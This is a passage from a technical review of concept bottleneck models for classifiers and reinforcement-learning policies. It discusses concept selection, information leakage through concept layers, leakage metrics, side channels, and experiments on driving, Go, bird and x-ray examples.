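V\* is the value of the best unrestricted policy, and V_c is the value of the best policy that sees only the chosen concepts. If the concepts never merge states with different Q-values, ε is zero and V_c equals V\*.

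The bound assumes that the concept values are correct and that ε comes from the optimal policy's Q-values. It is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the right-hand side is 20,000ε. If the agent can earn at most 1 point per step, no policy can have a value above 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005.

Real encoders make mistakes. Raman and colleagues prove that if the errors can fall anywhere, even nearly perfect encoders might make the two most different states look alike, however the concepts are chosen. They therefore add a version of their method that assumes errors are random and independent, and takes each concept's accuracy into account.

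The method, Decision-Relevant Selection, starts by running an ordinary trained policy to sample states and estimate their Q-values. An optimiser then picks a fixed number of concepts from a list of candidates. It tries to keep the total distance between merged states small while separating at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the ordinary policy takes different actions.

Raman and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure finds the smallest possible ε. That version has no 75% rule and must separate the most distant pairs first. They dropped the ordering requirement in their experiments because it led to worse policies. The bound still applies to whatever set the method picks, but the tested method isn't guaranteed to pick the best one.

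The researchers let the method choose a quarter of the candidate concepts in each of five environments and compared it with three simpler methods: random choice, choosing the concepts whose values vary most, and a greedy search for concepts that explain the Q-values. With true concept values, its reward was higher than the best of these by 159% in pole-balancing, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid game and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong with true values, but was among the best there when the values came from imperfect encoders. In the grid game, it consistently chose concepts about which way the agent was facing, which the simpler methods left out.

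The comparison with hand-made lists is much weaker evidence. It used the bird photographs from the original concept bottleneck work, for which people had cut 312 attributes down to 112. When set to select 112 attributes, the method chose exactly the same ones, and with 80 it came within 0.6% of the hand-made list's performance. But the test used a classifier, and taking the attributes that vary most also reproduced the human list. It is still unknown whether automatic selection can match a careful expert on a policy.

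People or a language model still have to write the list of candidate concepts. Pong had 228, mostly positions and speeds split at various thresholds. The selection criterion also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from intended reasons. If the brake lights ahead match the red light throughout the training data, the criterion favours neither, so a designer who knows which one is legitimate has to remove the other from the list.

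### Concepts that nobody named

An algorithm can discover the concepts without labels or lists. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) does this for Go on a seven-by-seven board. An ordinary agent first learns to play, and its encoder turns each position into 128 numbers. K-means, a standard clustering method, then sorts the positions into 64 groups with similar numbers. A new policy receives only the position's group number, such as 16 or 47, and chooses a move.

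This bottleneck is extremely narrow, but the best agent won about 99% of its games against GnuGo, an open-source Go program, with or without it.

Pravetz ran two tests to find out whether the groups matter. The first replaced the group number in each of 500 positions with five alternatives, and the move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. The policy receives only the group number, so the number was bound to influence the move. The percentage mostly measures how often two groups lead to different moves.

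In the second test, the agent played a random legal move whenever a particular group came up. Group 16 came up in 15.4% of positions, and randomising its moves cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Group 47 was the most common, at 33.0%, but randomising its moves lowered the win rate by only 9.4 points, so an auditor who judged importance by frequency would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

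None of this establishes what group 16 means. It might contain positions where the opponent is about to capture stones, a certain kind of opening, or a mixture that no Go player would recognise, and the win rate could fall by the same amount in each case. To turn the group into a concept, somebody would have to look at its positions, propose a description, and check whether people who use the description sort new positions the same way. Pravetz leaves verbal descriptions to future work.

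Even a good description of a group might not hold when the clustering is rerun. When Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the groupings had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.214, where 1 means identical and 0 is the level expected by chance. A second measure, normalised mutual information, was higher at 0.587, which Pravetz takes as a sign that much of the structure carries over. An auditor would still have to recheck the name of group 16 after every new clustering.

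The win rates are also weak evidence of strategy. Another agent's encoder put every position it met into a single group, so its policy could not respond to the board, yet the agent still won 98% of its games. GnuGo evidently loses to some fixed ways of playing on a board this small.

The same method failed on Breakout, where the score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the level of random play. The clusters grouped frames that looked alike but needed opposite moves because the ball was heading in different directions. In Raman and colleagues' terms, the concepts merged states that require different actions.

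*Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lets agents learn unnamed concepts and interprets them afterwards, using battles from the video game StarCraft II. In its main example, one concept responds strongly to a particular agent early in the fight, which the paper says is "likely due to being attacked" and losing health. This explanation is plausible, but the tunnel explanation in Breakout was plausible too, so it needs testing. A test would change the agent's health, keep the rest of the battle the same, and check whether the concept responds.

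## How extra information leaks through a concept layer

A test like that can show that a concept value responds to the agent's health, but it can't rule out that the value also responds to other things. Standard training doesn't prevent this, because the concept loss rewards a value for indicating whether, say, a pedestrian is in the lane, but doesn't penalise it for also indicating the weather. In the worst case, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025), the unit for one concept could encode the entire image and still meet its training objective, as long as the concept can be recovered from it.

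### One value, two facts

Suppose a driving policy has a single concept, "a pedestrian is in the lane". The road may also be wet, but the policy has no concept for this. The four combinations are equally likely, and hard braking on a wet road makes the car skid.

| Situation | Encoder's output | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, dry road | 0.95 | brake hard |
| Pedestrian, wet road | 0.75 | brake gently |
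| No pedestrian, dry road | 0.25 | drive on |
| No pedestrian, wet road | 0.05 | drive on |

An auditor who reads every value above 0.5 as "yes" will find the concept 100% accurate. But each situation has its own value, so the output also reveals whether the road is wet, which is one hidden bit. A head that brakes hard above 0.85, brakes gently between 0.5 and 0.85, and otherwise drives on will always be right. A head that receives only the rounded concept must brake the same way in both pedestrian cases, so it is right 75% of the time.

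Joint training can easily produce such values. With cross-entropy, the usual concept loss, the outputs in the table have an average loss of 0.17, while fully confident correct outputs would have a loss of zero. Telling the two pedestrian cases apart lowers the task loss by 0.35. The leak therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 2.

A larger λ doesn't necessarily help, because the encoder can encode the same bit in a smaller gap between its outputs. If it outputs 0.999 and 0.99 for the pedestrian cases, and 0.01 and 0.001 for the others, the concept loss is under 0.006 and the leak lowers the total loss until λ reaches about 60. On a screen that shows whole percentages, the pedestrian values would be 100% and 99%.

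The leak also spoils interventions. Suppose the encoder misses a pedestrian on a wet road. To correct it, the auditor has to overwrite the pedestrian value with a number, usually the 95th percentile of the encoder's outputs, which is 0.95 here. But this head responds to 0.95 as it would to a pedestrian on a dry road, so the car brakes hard and skids, even though the auditor was right that a pedestrian was there.

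### The first experiments

Margeloiu and colleagues found the effect in 2021 in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays through one clinical concept at a time instead of ten. For comparison, they also trained a head to predict the grade from the true value of the same concept. With the tenth concept, this head had a root mean square error of 0.80. The jointly trained model had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. Its single concept value was therefore carrying nearly all the information the model needed from the x-ray, including information unrelated to the concept it was named after.

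The separately trained models did much worse on this concept, with errors of 0.75 for sequential training and 0.79 for independent training. But joint training only partly explains the leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* used sequential training for the odd-or-even digit experiment described earlier, so the encoder had never been trained to tell odd from even.

Lockhart and colleagues explain how this can happen with a two-dimensional example. The data points form four clusters, at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point is in the upper half, and the target alternates from one cluster to the next, so knowing the concept doesn't help to predict the target. To learn the concept, the encoder finds a line between the halves, and its output depends on how far a point is from that line. The four clusters therefore get different outputs, much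 like the four road situations. A head predicted the target with 86% accuracy from these outputs, but with only 50% accuracy from rounded ones.

An encoder can leak extra information even if nothing in its training rewards leaking. For example, pedestrians may be harder to make out in rain, which would lower the encoder's confidence. A head trained on the encoder's outputs could then learn to treat low confidence as a sign of a wet road.

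In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) removed a significant fraction of the concepts from several datasets, and leakage rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and values above about 10 often harmed training.

Leakage also rose in seven of nine cases when the task was too complex for the model's linear head, which only adds up weighted concepts. Designers often choose linear heads to make the decision rule readable, but part of the rule may then move into the concept values, where auditors can't read it.

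Concept embedding models leak by design because they represent each concept with a vector of numbers, which leaves far more room for other information than a single number would. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result on bird photographs in which such models kept essentially the same accuracy after losing up to 90% of their concepts.

### Measuring the extra information

An auditor can't detect a leak from accuracy alone, even by checking both the concepts and the final answers. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, and both models scored 100% on concepts and final answers. When they gave each model's head the true concept values, one model's final-answer accuracy stayed the same and the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

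A drop in the replacement test shows that the head was relying on something other than the true concepts, but a model can leak without any drop, so researchers have turned to information theory. In the formulas below, cⱼ is the true value of concept j, ĉⱼ is the encoder's output for it, and y is the target. H(y) is the entropy of y, which is how uncertain y is before anything else is known, and I is mutual information, as before.

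Concept-task leakage, one of two scores that Parisini and colleagues propose, asks how much more the encoder's output reveals about the target than the true concept does:

CTLⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)] / H(y))

In the road example, the correct action has 1.5 bits of entropy. The true concept supplies 1 bit of information about it and the leaky value supplies all 1.5, so the score is (1.5 − 1)/1.5, or about 0.33. For a model with several concepts, the score is the average across concepts.

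This score is calculated for each concept separately, so it misses information that appears only in combinations, such as two values that match when the road is wet and differ when it is dry. It can also miss leakage in an inaccurate concept. If a value has half a bit too little information about pedestrians and half a bit of extra information about the road, the loss and the gain can cancel out in the score.

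Inter-concept leakage compares the concepts with each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Suppose the designers add a second concept, "the road is wet", and the encoder always predicts it correctly, with an output of exactly 0 or 1. The two concepts are independent, but the leaky pedestrian value still reveals the road state, which gives a score of 1/√2, or about 0.71. An auditor who overwrites "the road is wet" would change only one of the two values that carry that information to the head. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that this kind of leakage is always undesirable, while extra information about the task can be useful if it is well controlled. The score compares only pairs of named concepts, so it cannot detect leaked information about anything else, including the road state in the original example.

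Both scores tend to be higher in models that do badly when given true concept values. Across eight datasets or variants, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for concept-task leakage and from 0.41 to 0.86 for inter-concept leakage.

The uncertainty reduction ratio, which Almudévar and colleagues use, starts from a particular hidden property n, such as the state of the road. Let z be the full set of values that the encoder produces and c the true concepts:

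URR = [H(n | c) − H(n | c, z)] / H(n)

The ratio is estimated by training one small network to predict the hidden property n from the true concepts, and another to predict n from the true concepts plus the encoder's values. It depends on how much better the second network does. In the road example it is 100%, because the pedestrian value fully determines the road state. But somebody has to think of the hidden property and label it first, so an auditor who never thought of wet roads would not run this test.

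In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measure I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the encoder's outputs together give about the target beyond what the true concepts give. This doesn't require naming a hidden property. In the road example it is half a bit, because the road state matters only when there is a pedestrian. The true value can't be negative, but some of their estimates on small datasets were, and the results depended on the type of classifier they used. They tested the measure almost entirely on synthetic data.

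Debole and colleagues test for leakage more directly. They start with the concepts least correlated with the label and check whether the encoder's values for them predict the label better than the true values do.

### A near-zero score from a model that bypasses its concepts

All of these measures examine the concept values, so they are informative only if the decision depends on those values. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of this problem. Its benchmark consists of drawings of robots that belong to one of two invented types, depending on features such as head and foot shape. The researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, so they know which concepts matter and which a model is missing.

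In a comparison of four kinds of model trained on an incomplete set of concepts, concept-task leakage was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a probabilistic variant and 0.0017 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model's inter-concept leakage rounded to zero at four decimal places.

The energy-based model predicts the robot's type directly from an encoding of the image, and uses its concept values for this only after somebody intervenes on them. Because the label prediction doesn't otherwise go through the concept values, they contain almost no extra information about the label, which makes this model look like the cleanest of the four. An auditor should therefore trace the path from image to decision before calculating a leakage score. These scores come from a single training run, but the explanation is based on how the model works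 and doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Skirzyński and colleagues also used a simple test that would have exposed this model. They overwrote some of a model's concepts with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. The robot is unchanged, so the prediction should not change if the model relies only on those yes-or-no answers. With concepts from automated labelling, the energy-based model lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy on the robots they intervened on, while standard-style bottlenecks lost 5 to 11 points.

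An auditor can run this test without concept labels. But a drop in performance doesn't always mean that extra information was leaking, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. An output of 0.55 for "pedestrian" is a good reason for caution, but rounding turns both 0.55 and 0.99 into 1, so the head can't treat them differently.

### Penalising everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues add the term that the standard loss lacks. For each concept they penalise I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that value zⱼ still contains about the image x once the true concept is known. If this is zero, the value depends on the image only through its concept. The approach is called an information bottleneck, and they name the result a minimal concept bottleneck model. In the notation used earlier, its loss is

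L = T + λ · Σⱼ C + γ · Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ))

Here p(zⱼ | x) is the distribution of values that the encoder produces for this image, and q(zⱼ | cⱼ) is a distribution that depends only on the true concept. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from q, and γ is the weight on that difference.

For a yes-or-no concept, the target for the encoder's raw value is 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. The penalty is essentially the squared distance from that target. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes small differences hard to read.

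In the road example, the encoder computes raw values of about 2.9 and 1.1, then squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, which gives the outputs of 0.95 and 0.75. The penalty pulls both raw values towards 3, so the wet road and the dry road end up looking the same.

One experiment used MPI3D, a dataset of images of objects on a robot arm. The task was to name the object's shape. The concepts covered other properties of the scene, but the researchers left out the position along the horizontal axis to measure whether it leaked. Every bottleneck model in the table predicted its concepts with 100% accuracy.

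| Model | Leakage of horizontal position (URR) | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% |
| Minimal bottleneck, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% |
| Minimal bottleneck, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% |
| Minimal bottleneck, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The low score in the last row probably reflects the limits of the concepts rather than a failure of the new method. The concepts were still perfectly accurate, so the penalty had not damaged them, but they support a task accuracy of only about 25%. The other 75 points of the original score would then have come from information that none of the concepts is supposed to contain. Two other variants, whose heads receive only yes-or-no concepts, support this explanation, as both scored 24.2%.

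An auditor of the standard model would have seen perfect concepts and nearly perfect answers, and would probably have concluded that the concepts explained the answers. The problem is unusually severe in this experiment because the model has to predict an object's shape through concepts that don't include shape. The drop should be smaller with a more complete set of concepts.

The standard model also retained some information about the vertical position, with a ratio of 7.4%, although this position was irrelevant to the answer. The penalty reduced the ratio to zero even at the lowest setting of γ, as one would expect, because keeping this information did not help reduce the task loss.

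The same study's results on another dataset, Shapes3D, show that a low uncertainty reduction ratio can mislead. The hidden properties were the floor and wall colours. With a weak penalty the ratio was only 2.5%, but the model still classified the shape correctly 100% of the time, although yes-or-no concepts supported only about 30% accuracy. The colours had almost stopped leaking, but other information still leaked, most likely the shape itself, which was not one of the hidden properties measured.

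The penalty worked much less well on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the strongest version reduced the ratio only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and on bird photographs from 3.8% to 2.4%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information is still difficult when images vary a lot. Images from a car's camera are probably closer to these photographs than to MPI3D, so the zero in the table is no reason to expect zero for driving images.

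### Independent training and rounding

Independent training is one remedy that needs no new loss function. The head receives only 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no concept, so it can't learn that 0.75 means a wet road, as it could in sequential training. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only version of the original method that works as intended. In their x-ray experiment, the error with all ten concepts was only slightly higher, at 0.44 instead of 0.42.

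Two problems remain. If the head receives unrounded outputs, its training doesn't determine how it responds to a value such as 0.75, so the road can still affect the braking by accident. The encoder may also have learned the wrong cue for the concept. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. An encoder trained only on correct concept labels could still use the background as evidence of wings.

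The most obvious fix is to round each value to yes or no before it reaches the head, but researchers disagree about whether this stops all leakage. Lockhart and colleagues write that it does, and in their version of the digit experiment it reduced accuracy from 67% to 51%, about the level of guessing. Makonnen and colleagues, citing Mahinpei's team, say that rounded concepts can still leak information, though more weakly.

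How much extra information a rounded concept can carry seems to depend on the encoder's mistakes. If the concept always matches the truth, it can't contain anything else. If it is sometimes wrong, the mistakes may depend on something hidden. For example, false alarms about pedestrians might occur only on wet roads. A concept that is wrong 5% of the time can carry up to 0.29 bits of extra information per observation, and a layer of 100 such concepts can carry up to 29 bits. Ordinary mistakes probably carry much less, but an auditor should still check what the errors depend on as well as how many there are.

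Rounding also discards the encoder's genuine uncertainty about a concept, and Lockhart and colleagues propose a way to keep some of it. They run the encoder many times on the same input, each time with a random selection of its neurons switched off, then round each result and average the rounded values. If 70 of 100 runs round to 1 for "pedestrian", the head receives 0.7. On a dataset where the encoder's uncertainty was the useful signal, accuracy was 52% with plain rounding and 95% with this method. On the four clusters described earlier, where accuracy above chance would have meant leakage, the method stayed at 50%. Averaging the unrounded outputs instead caused leakage again, with 84% accuracy on the same clusters.

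### Swapping encoders and heads

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez suggest a test that treats leakage as information encoded so that only the head trained with that encoder can use it. They train several models separately on the same concepts, then connect one model's encoder to another's head. If the concept values represent the concepts they are named after, the swap should make little difference.

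In the road example, a second model might have learned the opposite code, with 0.95 for a pedestrian on a wet road and 0.75 for one on a dry road. Each model scores 100% with its own head. If the models swap heads, the car brakes hard for pedestrians on wet roads and gently for those on dry roads. It is then wrong whenever there is a pedestrian, and its score falls to 50%.

The researchers trained five models for each setting, all with joint training. They used bird photographs and a synthetic coloured-shapes task with ten concepts and five possible answers.

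| Task and concept weight λ | Own head | Swapped head | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, λ = 1 | 70.7% | 70.2% | 95.7% |
| Shapes, λ = 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Shapes, λ = 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| Shapes, λ = 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With the lowest weight on the concept loss, the models still named nearly every shape correctly, but their concept values were about as accurate as random guesses. The layer's concept names had become meaningless, which could not be detected from task accuracy.

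The bird result is more encouraging but doesn't contradict the earlier findings. Margeloiu and colleagues used a concept weight of only 0.01 on the same birds. The 112 bird attributes also contain nearly all the information needed to identify the species. A head given their true values predicted the species correctly 99.5% of the time, so hidden information could add less.

The test can also guide training. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one encoder with five heads at once and randomly hid a fifth of the concepts from each head, which makes a private code harder to maintain. With λ at 0.1, accuracy after a swap rose from 26% to 49%, still only half of what the models scored with their own heads.

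A good result after a swap doesn't rule out leakage, because separately trained encoders may all leak in the same way. If rain makes every encoder less confident about pedestrians, every head can learn to treat lower confidence as a sign of rain, and the swaps will work perfectly. Shared leakage is likely with Lockhart and colleagues' four clusters, because the leak there comes from the arrangement of the data and not from an arbitrary code. The swap test is better at detecting codes that arise by chance during training than hidden cues present in every encoder's training data.

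### What is known about policies

The experiments in this section all used classifiers or models that predict a grade. None of the studies discussed so far measures concept-task leakage, inter-concept leakage or the uncertainty reduction ratio in a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The closest work is Grupen's thesis, which used a form of joint training for multi-agent policies. Grupen compared them with other bottleneck designs and took the result as a sign that joint training wasn't performing better by "hacking" its concept estimates. The thesis also tests for leakage by replacing each agent's estimates with the true values from the environment. Zabounidis and colleagues made similar corrections in a tag game, and in simulation the defenders won at least as often with true values as with estimated ones. This is some evidence against a strong dependence on hidden information, but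 as with classifiers, a policy can pass this test and still leak.

Leakage may be worse in policies than in classifiers, though this is an inference that nobody has tested. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy over millions of steps, and if the reward signal reaches the encoder, it will reinforce any distortion of the concept values that earns more reward. Listing every concept a long task requires is also hard, and incomplete lists made leakage worse in classifiers. Holding the encoder fixed while the head learns, as Ye and colleagues do, removes the pressure on the encoder. The head could still learn to exploit patterns already in the encoder's outputs, as in sequential training, unless those outputs are rounded and accurate.

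Memory could make the problem worse, because it lets a head combine weak signals from many frames. Suppose a minimal bottleneck leaves a gap of 0.2 between the raw values for wet and dry roads, and the noise in each frame has a standard deviation of 1. The gap is nearly undetectable in a single frame. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, averaging over 400 frames reduces its standard deviation to 0.05, a quarter of the gap. At 20 frames per second, this takes 20 seconds of driving on the same road.

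But memory might also make leakage less useful. A head with memory can compare the pedestrian's current and earlier positions to work out which way the pedestrian is walking from the named concepts alone, so training is less likely to make the encoder hide that information in them. In a simulator, researchers could find out which effect is stronger by training policies with and without memory and swapping the encoders between separately trained copies of each.

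## What a bottleneck costs in performance

When Almudévar and colleagues penalised leakage strongly enough to remove it from the robot-arm images, accuracy fell to about 25%, because the named concepts did not contain what the task required. Researchers call this incompleteness. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses it as a conditional mutual information:

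I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, X)

Y is the correct answer, X the input and C the true concept values. H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the answer once the concepts are known, and H(Y | C, X) is the uncertainty once the input is known too. The difference is how much information the input adds about the answer beyond the concepts.

For the car whose only concept is "a pedestrian is in the lane", this is half a bit, because the state of the road matters only when there is a pedestrian.

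If I(Y; X | C) is zero, a strict bottleneck does not reduce performance in principle. Otherwise the designer can add a concept (here, "the road is wet"), accept the lower performance, or let information reach the head without passing through a named concept.

A value near zero isn't always safe to ignore. Suppose the missing concept is the pedestrian, who appears in one frame out of 10,000. Omitting it leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty per frame, but the car can't brake for pedestrians. The formula measures uncertainty about the answer, not how harmful a wrong answer is. Raman and colleagues' criterion suits policies better because it measures lost future reward.

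### Missing concepts and mistaken concepts

A strict bottleneck also loses performance when the encoder gets concepts wrong. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) classified bird species and 50 kinds of animals, using both a full and a shortened list of concepts for each. Their results help separate the two causes of lost performance.

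| Accuracy | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Strict bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Linear head given the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The strict models did about as well as the ordinary networks when they had the full concept lists, but the strict model with nine animal concepts was 24 points behind. Perfect concept values would have closed only eight points of that gap, so most of the gap comes from missing concepts.

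The bird result has a different explanation. The true values of the 22 concepts support 84.9% accuracy, far above the ordinary network's, so much of the strict model's loss of accuracy must come from mistaken concept values. Some of these mistakes may be unavoidable, because the dataset records concepts per species, not per photograph. A bird's belly colour counts as known even if the photograph shows only its back. Shortening the list of concepts probably also makes each mistake more harmful, because a head with 112 attributes can use the correct ones to compensate for a wrong one.

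Raman and colleagues found both effects in policies. In the pole-balancing game, an agent with two concepts could score no more than 38 on a scale from 0 to 100. With three concepts, it reached 77 when the encoders were 95% accurate, but no more than 43 when they were 85% accurate. In the grid game, the number of concepts determined how well the agent eventually played, while encoder accuracy mainly affected how quickly it learned.

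### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers have been too hostile to leakage. Labels are expensive and nobody can list every useful concept in advance, so concept lists are normally incomplete. A model restricted to the information in an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and few people will want to use it. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends "benign leakage", which has to meet two conditions.

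The definition splits what the head receives into two parts. C̄ᵢ is the part that changes when somebody corrects concept i, and R is everything else that the model carries beyond the named concepts. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

so R must supply whatever the concepts leave out. The second, localization, is

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the part of R attached to concept i, Ĉ₋ᵢ is the model's representation of the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ is their true values. The part that a correction changes must be as informative about the answer as the concept itself.

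The leaky encoder in the road example fails because correcting the pedestrian value also deletes the hidden information about the road. A benign version would have a pedestrian value of 0 or 1 and a separate, unnamed unit that indicates a wet road. When an auditor corrects a missed pedestrian, the unnamed unit keeps its value, so the car brakes gently. The pedestrian value supplies 1 bit, and the unnamed unit supplies the missing 0.5 bits.

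Such unnamed units form a side channel, also called a residual layer. Adding one is not enough, because the head might take everything from the side channel and ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds another term to the training loss:

L_int = average of T(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after its concept values are replaced with the true values c, and T is the task loss as before. During training, the head receives the correct concepts along with the unchanged side channel.

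A short proof connects this loss to sufficiency. If T is cross-entropy, the head is flexible enough, and a correction changes only the concept part, then the lowest loss the head can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data fix H(Y | C), so reducing the loss means increasing I(Y; R | C). Localization has no such proof, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the supplied concept values is simpler than encoding the same facts again elsewhere.

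In one experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without a concept loss but overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values during training. The values the network itself computed for those units came to follow the concepts. A unit's value was higher for an image with its concept than for one without it about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The main test used the 22 bird concepts and a side channel of 500 units. The model with the side channel classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for the strict model. On the same measure of concept quality, it scored 93.7% and the strict model 93.9%. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each linear head used for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the strict model. Without the extra loss, only 2.01 matched.

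Correcting the model's concepts also improved its accuracy. Marcou and colleagues confirm that this benefit depends on training. With a side channel of 500 units, corrections hardly changed the accuracy of a model trained without the extra loss, but they helped a great deal when the loss was included.

Marcou and colleagues also let corrections update the side channel. By contrast, *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a design in which the side channel keeps its old value after a correction, even if that value reflects the same mistake. Marcou and colleagues' model learns how concept values and the side channel's unnamed units vary together. If a concept has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a unit, raising the concept's raw value by 2 raises the unit's expected value by 1. With all 22 bird concepts corrected, the model's accuracy exceeded 90%, which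 is higher than the true concepts alone support.

### Undeclared reasons in the side channel

These experiments show that a model with a large side channel can still be accurate and correctable. But an auditor may also need to rule out reliance on anything undeclared, and benign leakage doesn't help with that.

Sufficiency even works against auditing, because a sufficient side channel has to carry everything that helps predict the answer in the training data, including shortcuts. Suppose the brake lights of the car ahead predict when the human driver brakes, even after the named concepts are known. A sufficient side channel must then include them. The pedestrian value can still be perfectly localized, so a policy can satisfy both sufficiency and localization and yet brake because the car in front does. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as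 a problem of neural networks in general. That is a fair defence of leakage, but finding such shortcuts is one of the main reasons to build a concept layer.

The similarity of the top five weights is also limited evidence. The head has 500 unnamed inputs, and many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If five concepts have weights of 1 and the 500 unnamed inputs have weights of 0.05, the concepts can contribute up to 5, while the unnamed inputs can contribute up to 25 when they are all fully active and push the output in the same direction. The difference matters because the two models' accuracies are 25.7 points apart, so they must give different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs.

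Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with incomplete concepts also explains only part of the task and is far less accurate, so there is little reason to prefer it. This is right about the task, but an auditor wants an explanation of the model's decisions, and a truly strict model can provide one even when it does the task badly. Although the car with only a pedestrian concept can't represent the reason for braking gently on a wet road, its braking depends only on the pedestrian value, so an auditor can work out that it will skid. With a side channel the car brakes better, but nobody can list what else might make it brake.

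The reply is stronger in practice than in this example, because many supposedly strict bottlenecks leak information. The choice of model also depends on the purpose of the audit. A doctor who reviews every diagnosis may reasonably choose the more accurate model, while a regulator who has to rule out a forbidden reason needs either a strict model or a way to measure what the side channel does.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, offer such a measure. They point out that a model can respond well to corrections while its side channel still carries much of the information for the task. Their sidechannel independence score compares the model's answer with the one it gives when the side channel has a value that doesn't depend on the input:

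SIS = share of inputs for which the two answers agree

In the road example, replacing the wet-road unit with a constant makes the car brake the same way for every pedestrian. This changes the car's action in one of the four situations, so the score is 75%.

Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a digit-addition task where the concepts were sufficient and the head could have used them. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a model uses its side channel only when it has to. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two answers raised the scores and made the models more responsive to corrections.

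Sometimes the penalty barely reduced performance. In a model that judged whether the person in a photograph was young, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8% with the penalty, and most of the largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair.

Other remedies were less effective. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* switches off the whole side channel at random during training, so that the head learns to predict without it. In Debot and Marra's comparison, a similar method raised the score only up to a point. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) tries to keep the side channel from repeating information already in the concepts. This makes the named concepts more meaningful, but the side channel can still carry any amount of other information.

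The score is an average over test inputs. With 1,000 independent examples it is accurate to within about four percentage points, but only for new inputs of the same kind. Consecutive frames from a car are not independent, and a rare shortcut may not appear in them. Even at a score of 99%, the side channel would change one decision every five seconds on average in a car making 20 decisions a second.

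### Side channels in policies

Zabounidis and colleagues directly compared a strict policy with one that had a side channel in the tag game. They gave the second policy only three concepts: the attackers' strategy, the target, and whether an opponent was in range. Distances and angles had to pass through 23 unnamed units. During training, the researchers reduced the correlation between these units and the named concepts.

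In the two-against-two game, adding the side channel to those three concepts raised the win rate from 23% to 51%, closing about half the gap to the strict policy with all the concepts. But the 51% is an average of two training runs with very different results. In the five-against-five game, the policy with the side channel won only 32% of its games, about the same as the ordinary policy.

The policy didn't always learn to use the missing information, even when it had room for it. The positions and orientations were already in its observations, but reinforcement learning often failed to extract anything useful from them. By contrast, the strict policy's encoder was trained with labels for the information it had to extract.

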